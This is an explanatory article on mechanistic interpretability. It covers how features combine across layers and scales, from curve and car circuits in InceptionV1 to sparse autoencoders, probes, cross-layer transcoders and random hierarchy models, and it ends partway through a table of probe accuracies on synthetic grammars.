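# How features combine across the layers and scales of neural networks, and what probes and sparse autoencoders miss

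## What are features, and in what sense do they have scales?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list, and training adjusts the network's weights until the last list yields good predictions. Nobody writes the steps in between by hand, and interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what they are. Much of it starts from the idea that a network first detects simple properties of its input, such as edges, and then combines them into more complex ones, such as wheels and then cars.

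An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at one layer for one position of the input. In text, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, keeps one vector per token and updates it at each layer. This vector is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token before any processing) and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

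Each block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention takes information from the vector at one token and adds it to the vector at another. The MLP layer works on each position separately, using neurons with a nonlinear response. Both layers take their input from the residual stream through a linear map and add their output back to it, so each layer's output stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. The stream also becomes crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already added their output.

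### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, but researchers don't fully agree on what qualifies. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. They reject "any function of the input" as too loose, since a mixture of "cat" and "car" would count, and "any property that people can understand" as too narrow, since a protein model might detect a chemical structure nobody has named yet. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) stay agnostic on whether networks consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They do report that similar features appear in separately trained models, which supports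 the first view. The same doubt applies to hierarchies of features, because their levels could come from the tool used to find the features.

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features as directions in activation space, which may combine many neurons. Each feature has its own direction, and the network represents the feature's presence by adding some multiple of that direction to the activation. In word embeddings, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A feature can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the input, but the step from feature values to activation is linear.

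A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network uses these slightly overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. In the toy-model experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. A nonlinear response can filter out this interference only if few features are active at once.

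Superposition is a hypothesis about large models, and a neuron with several meanings does not prove it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features could be exactly perpendicular and merely fail to line up with the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned directions meant to replace them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observe that most work on superposition assumes sparse, uncorrelated features. Hierarchical features such as "dog" and "animal" don't fit that assumption, because every dog is an animal and the two are therefore correlated.

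### The linear representation hypothesis

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives these ideas a formal statement. Let $x$ be an activation with $m$ dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds for $x$ if

$$x = Dz,$$

where $D$ is a dictionary of $p$ directions, each of length 1, and $z$ lists how strongly each direction is present. Three conditions apply:

- There are many more directions than dimensions: $p \gg m$.
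- Different directions are nearly orthogonal: $|D_i^\top D_j| \le \varepsilon$ for every pair $i \ne j$, with $\varepsilon$ small.
- The code is sparse: at most $k$ entries of $z$ differ from zero, with $k \ll p$.

The conditions depend on one another. Packing many concepts into few dimensions forces their directions to overlap, and a simple linear readout can recover the active concepts only if the overlaps are small and few concepts are active at once.

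The hypothesis is best taken as a working model that fits many concepts but not all. The same paper cites evidence that the feature for days of the week has more than one dimension, and that a network trained on a simple copying task formed "onion-like" representations that no linear readout can recover.

### Two instruments: the sparse autoencoder and the probe

In a real network, researchers can record $x$ but know neither $D$ nor $z$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns both from a large sample of activations. Its encoder computes the code, and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

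$$z = \Pi\{W^\top(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b\}, \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

$W$, $b$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ are learned weights and offsets, and $\Pi$ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes every negative value. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which may or may not match a feature of the network. Training minimises a loss that, in the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, comes to

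$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second sums the sizes of the latents' activations, which favors codes that use few latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two. Later variants add auxiliary terms or cap the number of active latents directly. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents for an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

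The loss uses only the activation $x$ at one place in the network, with no term for how earlier layers produced $x$ or what later layers do with it. A transcoder instead learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

A probe needs a label where an SAE needs none. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations, and in the linear form of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, it reads

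$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $h_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training fits $W$ and $b$ for that one layer and leaves the network untouched. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

Linear probes trained at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, had an error in naming the object of 0.99 at the raw pixels and 0.31 after the last block. A linear classifier can therefore use more of the information about the image in later layers, even though those layers contain no more of it than the pixels do.

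### Depth, granularity and span

People who say that features exist at different scales may have any of three orderings in mind.

Depth is the position of a layer in the network, and the falling error in ResNet-50 is a pattern in depth.

Granularity is how general a concept is: "animal" is coarser than "dog". Researchers vary the granularity of SAE latents mainly by changing the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer and looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one. The middle one had three: one responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that decode to readable text. The largest had many more. When several specific latents replace a general one in this way, it is called feature splitting. Latents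 could also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so they did not form a tidy tree.

Span is how much of the input a feature covers. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) measured it by treating one neuron's activations along a text as a signal and splitting that signal into slow and fast waves. Their five bands run from words (waves of 1–2 tokens) through clauses (2–8), sentences (8–32) and paragraphs (32–256) to whole documents (over 256). They trained probes on one band at a time in BERT, an early transformer language model. Part of speech was easiest to read from the fastest band and topic from the slowest, where it was also easier to read than from the unfiltered activations. The separation is imperfect. *Spectral Probing* (2022), which learned its filters instead of fixing them in advance, found no task whose filter fully excluded the slow waves.

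The three orderings do not always agree. Early layers can hold broad, general features, and later layers can hold small, specific ones. In the sentence "Mozart finished the quartet in Vienna and dedicated it to Haydn," the topic, classical music, is coarse in span because it covers the whole sentence and probably the whole document. Yet the embeddings of "Mozart" and "quartet" already indicate the topic before the first layer. The referent of "it" is narrow in span because it is a property of a single token, but the embedding of "it" is the same in every sentence and so cannot contain the referent. Attention has to bring that information over from "quartet."

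There is evidence that real models behave like this. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, found that BERT's embeddings for "mozart", "beethoven" and "schubert" are more similar to one another than to those for "frog" or "algebra". They also proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer with frozen attention, the best embeddings place words of the same topic closer together on average. The proof assumes that every word belongs to exactly one topic, which isn't true of real words. In BERT, the effect is stronger for words tied to few topics. Other broad properties also appear early. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B distinguished two prompt styles with 0.962 accuracy at layer 1, close to its peak of 0.988 at layer 5.

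A feature can be readable in early layers but easier to read in later ones. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports probes on LLaDA, a 32-layer language model that generates text by diffusion instead of strictly left to right. The probes read sentiment with 86.4% accuracy at layer 0 and over 97% in later layers, while accuracy for topic peaked at 95.7% at layer 28. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) likewise found that scientific topics separate more cleanly towards the final layers. Broad span and great depth therefore go together to some extent, but a feature's layer cannot be inferred from its span. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the identity of the current token, a feature with a narrow span, is easiest to read in the earliest layers, gets harder to read in the middle,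 and partly recovers later.

### Three relations called hierarchy

"Hierarchy" is similarly ambiguous, but its ambiguity is more harmful because people can mistakenly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

A wheel is part of a car, but an image with a wheel may not contain a car, and a car photographed from above may show no wheels. The bands of Tamkin and colleagues also depend on this part-whole relation, since several words make up a phrase.

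A dog is a kind of animal, so the presence of the child feature "dog" logically implies the presence of its parent, "animal". Feature splitting suggests this relation, and feature absorption (a general latent's failure to fire on cases that a specific latent has taken over) can arise only within it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also gives the relation a geometric form, based on earlier work by Park and colleagues. Concepts at different levels of a hierarchy have orthogonal directions ($D_i^\top D_j = 0$ whenever the levels of $i$ and $j$ differ), but concepts at the same level may overlap.

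The third relation is between the input and the result of a computation. A network asked for the capital of the state that contains Chicago might first compute "Illinois" from "Chicago" and then "Springfield" from "Illinois". The network uses each feature to compute the next, but Springfield is neither a kind of Illinois nor a whole made of states. Composition, the computation of a new feature from two or more earlier ones, is an example of this relation.

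If the directions for "dog" and "animal" are orthogonal, as the geometry predicts, the network might have detected "animal" first and narrowed it down to "dog", or detected "dog" directly and derived "animal" from it. Both routes could produce the same geometry. The three base64 latents are a clearer example because they all describe the activations of a single layer, so their similarity cannot show that the network built any of them from the others.

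Evidence of computation has to connect one place in the network with another. Cunningham and colleagues took a step toward this by picking a layer-5 latent that responds inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis, then searching earlier layers for the latents that cause it to activate. If an image network computes "car" from its wheel detector, the feature for a part of the car is also an input to the car feature. Establishing this requires showing both that the detector responds to wheels and that the car feature depends on it.

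### What single-scale analysis holds fixed

An analysis is single-scale if it fixes one layer, one dictionary size or one token position. It can fix one of these while varying another. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), for instance, uses a separate probe for personality traits at every layer, but applies each probe only to the final token of the sentence. *It's How You Ask* averages over all tokens, which avoids choosing a position but discards everything that varies between positions. In the terms of Tamkin and colleagues, the average keeps only the lowest-frequency component.

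The standard SAE holds all three scales fixed. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE decomposed one MLP layer with one dictionary of 4,096 latents and encoded each token's activation separately.

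## How do image networks build objects out of edges and curves?

Researchers first followed features from layer to layer in convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) picked one activation in an inner layer, set all others in that layer to zero, and passed the result back to the pixels through a "deconvnet", which applies transposed versions of the network's own filters. This gives an approximate image of the pattern that caused the activation.

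Images like these show what the neurons at each depth respond to, but not how one layer's neurons arise from those of the layer before. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed working this out from the weights. They studied InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into categories. In a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared the task to reading computer code with undefined variables, because the weights between neurons mean nothing until one understands the neurons. According to the project's overview, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the first five layers lead from raw pixels to curves, circles and spirals, and then to eyes and very small heads.

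### Why depth limits span

A convolutional layer has a grid of activation vectors, one for each position in the image, and applies the same weights at every position. If $h_i(p)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $p$, then neuron $j$ in the next layer computes

$$h_j(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_{ij}(\delta)\, h_i(p+\delta)\Big).$$

The offset $\delta$ runs over a small window around $p$. With a 5×5 window, 25 weights connect each pair of neurons and can be drawn as a small picture. A positive weight at the lower left means that neuron $i$ excites neuron $j$ when $i$ is active to the lower left of $p$, and a negative weight there means that $i$ inhibits $j$.

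The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the image that can affect it. If layer $\ell$ has windows $k_\ell$ positions wide and moves them in steps of $s_\ell$, the width of the field in pixels is

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{\ell-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1.$$

Three successive layers with windows of width 3 have receptive fields 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide if the windows move in steps of 1, and 3, 7 and 15 pixels wide if they move in steps of 2.

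Depth therefore limits how large a shape a neuron in a convolutional network can detect. An early neuron can't detect a shape wider than its receptive field, whereas BERT's embeddings can carry the topic of a whole document before the first layer. A late neuron can still respond to something small, but in practice theShapes detected in InceptionV1 do get larger with depth. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found circle detectors of many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers. The same arrangement of weights builds small circles from small curves and, in later layers, large circles from large curves.

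### From lines to curves

The curve circuit starts with line detectors. A line detector has positive weights from neurons that detect a change of colour across the line, and negative weights from neurons that detect a change along it.

A curve changes direction along its length, so a straight line matches it only where the two have the same slant. To detect a whole arc, a neuron needs inputs for successive orientations, each in the right place. InceptionV1 builds curve detectors over several layers. The layer conv2d2 has detectors for small concentric curves and for lines with short perpendicular lines sticking out. The next layer, mixed3a, has early curve detectors, which still respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The layer after that, mixed3b, has ten full curve detectors, each for a different orientation. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but not to the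 same curves turned by 180 degrees.

The full curve detectors get most of their input from early curve detectors and line detectors. Olah and colleagues drew the 5×5 weights between an early and a full curve detector of the same orientation, and the positive weights formed a curve. At every point along this arc, the early detector excites the full one if it detects a small piece of curve tangent to the arc. If the early detector has a slightly different orientation, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that it fits better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, which probably explains why the response to upside-down curves disappears.

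The pattern also rotates with the curve, so a detector for a curve turned by 90 degrees has its weights turned by 90 degrees too. It would be hard to get this regularity by reading meaning into random numbers, but the drawings make the circuit look somewhat cleaner than it is. Olah and colleagues say in *Equivariance* that they chose four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easier to see. The weights drawn in *Zoom In* also come from multiplying two successive convolutions together and ignoring the ReLU between them.

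In the next layer, mixed4a, the network combines curves into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Dataset images showed that one neuron there responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant. It had looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles.

### Testing the curve detectors

A neuron that is active on photographs of curves might be responding to something that accompanies them. For example, many of the photographs that most activate neuron 379, one of the ten in mixed3b, are of clocks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore drew artificial curves and varied their properties systematically. Curves with the right orientation and curvature raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on dataset images. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles had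 a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they rotated natural images, one curve detector's response fell while its neighbour's rose.

Results on ordinary photographs are less clear. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and strong activations reliably coincided with curves. But when the researchers weighted the images by activation size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. As evidence, they visualized the mixed3a neurons that had contributed to the activation, and these pictures often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. However, such a picture will contain a curve whenever an early curve detector contributed, even if that detector was wrong, so this check is weaker than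 it looks. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the neurons' responses by several standard deviations.

In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built the circuit from scratch, setting a network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The handmade curve neurons responded approximately as the learned ones do across a range of radii and orientations, so the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves in much the same way. The learned weights may also do something else, and *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role its authors don't understand.

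All this took far longer than planned. The researchers had allowed a week for the curve family and spent months on it.

### From wheels and windows to a car

A neuron in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of the network, detects cars. Olah and colleagues found that wheel detectors excite it from the bottom of its convolutional window and that detectors for car windows excite it from the top. In a photograph of a car from the side, the neuron's weighted sum is large at the middle of the car, because the wheel detectors active below and the window detectors active above both have positive weights there. A stack of tyres would supply only the wheel part of that sum, and wheels above windows would not line up with the positive weights.

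In this circuit, the network detects the parts before the whole, and one can inspect the weights that connect them. There is less evidence than for curves, because *Zoom In* reports no tests with drawn cars and no handmade car detector. The account therefore rests on the weights and on the interpretation of the neurons they connect.

InceptionV1 also has a four-layer circuit for dog heads that does more than add up parts. Over three of those layers, it has separate detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each side inhibits the other. A neuron then combines the two and responds to a dog's head facing either way. The positions of the parts matter, so the circuit doesn't respond to just any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck gets excitation from a head only on the correct side. Some shorter paths bypass the left and right detectors,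 so those detectors don't account for all dog-head detection.

### The car feature disappears into other neurons

The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than forming a better car detector. This is superposition, and the car circuit is more direct evidence for it than a neuron with two meanings would be alone. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so the mixing cannot be merely a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues think that the mixing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

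This makes the weights much harder to interpret. Suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, and has a positive weight to a neuron in the next layer that responds to both snouts and headlights. The weight could connect dogs with snouts or cars with headlights, and its value doesn't show which. If each neuron has five meanings, a single weight could stand for any of 25 connections. Reading the weights worked for curves because each curve neuron has one main meaning. After mixed4c, the car feature no longer has its own neuron to follow.

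It is also unclear how typical the readable circuits are, because Olah and colleagues selected them by hand from one network. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but they call their evidence that the same features and circuits form across networks anecdotal. Curve detectors are easier to verify than most, since anyone can draw a curve and check whether the detector responds. For features such as cars, a sceptic can argue that the network responds mainly to textures. This is hard to rule out from photographs, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be active on many of the same ones.

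### What sparse dictionaries added

Sparse autoencoders can separate the meanings of neurons that have several. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained them on the first five layers, with two to eight times as many dictionary features as neurons. Most positions in a photograph are background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

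The curve family provided a good test because the ten neurons in mixed3b leave two wide ranges of orientation without a dedicated detector. Cammarata and colleagues had suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps. Gorton found latents for several of the missing orientations and tested them with the same kind of drawn curves. This is better evidence than finding a latent that merely looks sensible, since one could already predict from the known detectors what the missing ones should respond to.

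One double curve neuron split into three latents: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty to check whether the third latent was an autoencoder error. As the penalty rose, the double latent weakened and the two single ones grew. This supports the idea that the neuron holds two features in superposition, but it also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the paper a very early report based on examples.

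Gorton's latents are better parts for a circuit, but Gorton's paper doesn't connect them. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, tried to do this in the middle layers, where the neurons are harder to interpret. Each autoencoder covered a whole layer and had 32 latents active at a time. Bozoukov describes a progression from animals in particular poses, to general animal features, to features of particular species. In the one circuit the paper traces, mixed4b latents for animals facing left and right lead to a mixed4c latent for animal faces, which leads to mixed4d latents for white fluffy fur and dog legs.

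Bozoukov found each link by removing the activation vector that best matched a latent, identifying the vector in the next layer that changed most, and choosing the latent closest to that vector. This procedure returns a successor for any latent, even when the connection is very weak, so a single chain is weak evidence for a general progression. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports what happens to the car feature after mixed4c.

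### Cross-layer transcoders in vision transformers

Newer image models are often transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each one as a token. Many also add a summary token that collects information for the final classification. Attention can bring information from any patch to any other in the first layer, so a feature's depth doesn't limit how much of the image it can respond to, the way it does in a convolutional network.

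In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A cross-layer transcoder rebuilds the output of each MLP layer from sparse codes taken at that layer and all earlier ones. They used two 12-layer versions of CLIP, with patches of 32 and 16 pixels, and made the code at each layer 16 times as wide as the activation. On average across layers, the transcoders explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the dataset and the type of sparsity.

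The researchers then replaced the MLP outputs with the reconstructions and let the errors accumulate from layer to layer. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary transcoders, which use only the code from the same layer. The table gives the resulting classification accuracy, in percent, for the version with 32-pixel patches when 128 latents are active per token at each layer.

| MLP outputs replaced | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, cross-layer | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, cross-layer |
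|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Summary token, all layers | 61.40 | 61.74 | 80.46 | 80.86 |
| All tokens, last five layers | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| All tokens, all layers | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the MLPs works for the summary token and for late layers. It fails when it includes the patches in early layers, where one would expect edges and curves to combine into parts of objects. The good result for the summary token is little evidence about that process, because the original MLPs still process the patches. Even for the summary token, the replacement can match the original model's accuracy while predicting different labels. On CIFAR-100, it changed 10.4% of the predicted labels.

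The cross-layer version is no more accurate than the ordinary one when it replaces everything, but it has the advantage of dividing each reconstructed output into contributions from individual layers. Most of the output for patches comes from the code at the same layer, while the output for the summary token comes from many layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the scores given to these contributions on the final layer. Removing the highest-scoring contribution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the top four gave 80.56%. The scores did less well on CIFAR-100, where removing the top contribution lowered accuracy from 61.31% to 59.68% and keeping only the top four lowered it almost as much, to 59.96%.

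A score for a whole layer also doesn't show which features it contributed. For a rough idea, Chatzoudis and colleagues took a photograph of a surfer and searched for training images with similar codes at each layer. Early layers returned images with similar colours and layout, middle layers returned similar arrangements of people and objects, and the last layers returned other surfers. This resembles the progression in InceptionV1, but it doesn't trace any feature back to the earlier ones from which the network computes it. The researchers leave that to future work, along with the attention layers, which their transcoders do not model.

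## Why would a network learn features in levels, and what happens when the true levels are known?

The car circuit in InceptionV1 looks like a hierarchy of parts, but nobody has a list of the true parts of a photograph to compare it with. Theorists avoid this problem by generating artificial data from a hierarchy they chose. They can then work out why a layered network should learn that hierarchy, and check whether trained networks represent its levels.

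### What depth saves

Suppose that a label depends on eight symbols, each with eight possible values. A table that lists the label for every input needs $8^8$ entries, or about 16.8 million. Now suppose that the label can be computed by a tree of functions, which combine the symbols in adjacent pairs, then combine the results in pairs until a single value remains. The tree has seven functions. If each result also has eight possible values, each function needs a table of only 64 entries, for a total of 448. A deep network can compute each level of the tree in its own layer, while a network with one hidden layer has only one intermediate step between the symbols and the label.

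Similarly, deep networks can represent such functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones, according to a 2017 review by Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues cited in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023).

Training may still fail to find the compact solution. Take inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be the product $x_1x_2x_3$. Two multiplications compute it, but no single input and no pair of inputs correlates with the label. A network that has worked out $x_1x_2$ predicts no better than one that has worked out nothing, so training gets no hint that it is on the right track. A staircase function supplies the missing hints:

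$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

A learner can find $x_1$ first, then the variable that forms a useful product with it, and then the third variable. With 100 inputs, each step takes at most about 100 guesses. If the learner had only the three-variable product to learn from, it could need up to 161,700 guesses, one for each possible triple.

### The random hierarchy model

Whether a network can learn a hierarchy depends on how much the lower levels reveal about the label. Cagnetta and colleagues designed the random hierarchy model to study this. The model is a simple context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace hidden symbols with strings of symbols until only visible tokens remain. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) presents such grammars as a natural way to describe language, visual scenes and code.

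The model has $n$ classes, $L$ levels and $v$ symbols per level. The label expands into $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and so on, which gives an input of $s^L$ tokens. Each label and each symbol has $m$ possible expansion rules. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No two symbols can produce the same string, so an input never has two possible labels.

Take $s=2$, $L=3$, $m=4$ and $n=8$. The label expands into two symbols, then four, then eight tokens. This involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with four options each, so every class has $4^7$ = 16,384 inputs, and there are 131,072 in total. The general formula is

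$$P_{\max} = n\,m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}.$$

The vocabulary needs at least six symbols, because the eight labels need 32 different pairs and five symbols form only 25.

The number of training examples that a deep network needs grows much more slowly:

$$P^* \simeq n\,m^L.$$

In the example this is 512, or 0.4% of all inputs. With a fourth level, the inputs would have 16 tokens and number about 8.6 billion, but the predicted number of training examples needed would rise only to 2,048. Cagnetta and colleagues found this law by training networks on many versions of the model and recording when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The law holds best for large $m$, so 512 is a rough estimate for this small example.

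The deep networks in these experiments were mostly convolutional, with one more layer than the hierarchy has levels. Two-layer networks learned the task only after seeing a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. But even deep networks needed exponentially many examples in the "lazy" regime, in which training fits the labels without learning new features. And when the researchers chose rules under which no group of tokens correlated with the label, the same problem as with the product $x_1x_2x_3$, deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on over 90% of all inputs.

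### Finding the interchangeable groups

Random rules nearly always leave some correlation for the network to use. Suppose the symbol A can expand into the pairs *pq*, *rs*, *tu* or *wx*. The choice is random and independent of the label, so at a given position all four pairs occur equally often in any one class. Cagnetta and colleagues call such pairs synonyms. Pairs from a different symbol usually have different frequencies, so a learner can identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs in each class. If it then represents each set of synonyms in the same way, it reduces eight tokens to four symbols, and it can repeat the procedure to reduce those to two.

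The counting argument also explains the formula for $P^*$. The relative difference in class frequency between pairs that are not synonyms is about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. In a sample of $P$ examples, the random error in these frequencies is about $\sqrt{nmv/P}$. The difference becomes detectable when the two are equal, at $P = n\,m^L$. Each extra level weakens the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so the learner needs $m$ times as many examples to detect it.

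Cagnetta and colleagues' proof that gradient descent can find synonyms in this way covers only a two-layer network that sees one group of tokens. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to a whole deep convolutional network, which needs close to $m^L$ samples. The network is given $s$ in advance and trained one layer at a time. The proof does not settle whether shallow networks must fail. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, also trained one layer at a time. Neither proof covers training all layers together, which is the usual practice.

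To see whether trained networks do treat synonyms alike, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of tokens with their synonyms and measured how much each layer changed:

$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \|f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle \|f_k(x) - f_k(y)\|^2\rangle}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation at layer $k$, $P_l$ swaps all groups at level $l$ for random synonyms, and $y$ is an unrelated input. A value near 1 means the swap changes the activation as much as replacing the whole input with $y$ would, and a value near 0 means the swap barely changes it.

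In a four-layer network trained on a three-level hierarchy, layer 2 and all later layers were insensitive to swaps between synonymous token pairs. Layers 3 and 4 were also insensitive to swaps one level higher, and layer 4 to swaps at the top level. The first layer can't achieve this insensitivity because a single linear transformation is generally not enough. Each layer after the first therefore adds one level of the hierarchy. But the network doesn't need more data for the higher levels than for the lower ones, since its sensitivity to swaps fell at the same training-set size for all levels.

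This test measures what a layer has discarded, which an ordinary probe doesn't. A probe could read the symbol A from a layer that still represents *pq* and *rs* quite differently.

### Grammars in which the groups vary in length

In the random hierarchy model, tokens 1 and 2 always belong together. But phrases in natural language vary in length, so a learner also has to work out where they begin and end. In "the complex houses students", the first three words look like a noun phrase until "students" shows that "houses" is a verb.

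Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, allowed each symbol to expand into either two or three others. The tokens *abc* might then be one group of three, or a group *ab* followed by the start of another group. Their proposed algorithm again uses correlations with the label. With a large vocabulary, real pairs have much stronger correlations than neighbours from different groups. For groups of three, the algorithm first has to subtract the correlations due to the pairs inside them. It then replaces each group with a symbol and repeats the procedure. With $m_2$ rules for pairs, $m_3$ for triples, $v$ classes and equal chances of the two group sizes, the predicted need for examples comes to

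$$P^* \simeq v\,m_3\,(8m_2)^{L-1}.$$

The amount of data needed still grows by a constant factor with each level. In experiments with two and three levels, it rose with vocabulary size as predicted, both in convolutional networks and in a transformer. At three levels, a network designed around groups of two and three needed far less data than the transformer, with an ordinary convolutional network in between. Architecture therefore affects the amount of data needed, even if the scaling is the same. Parley and colleagues haven't shown that gradient descent carries out their algorithm, and their networks learned to classify whole strings rather than predict the next token.

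In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers to predict the next token in strings from grammars they had designed to be hard to parse. The transformers were the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The hardest of the main grammars has seven levels, counting the root and the tokens, and only three symbols at each level below the root. Each symbol has three or four rules, and half of the strings are longer than 247 tokens. The training data consisted of 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings, without the trees that produced them.

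Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict the symbol above each token at every level of the tree. The probe combines activations from the whole string because the first token of a phrase often isn't enough to identify what kind of phrase it begins. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for the hardest grammar. DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, learns by filling in masked tokens. The "fixed attention" column is for a transformer whose attention averages over the same preceding positions regardless of the text.

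| Levels above the tokens | GPT-2, original | GPT-2, relative positions | Fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

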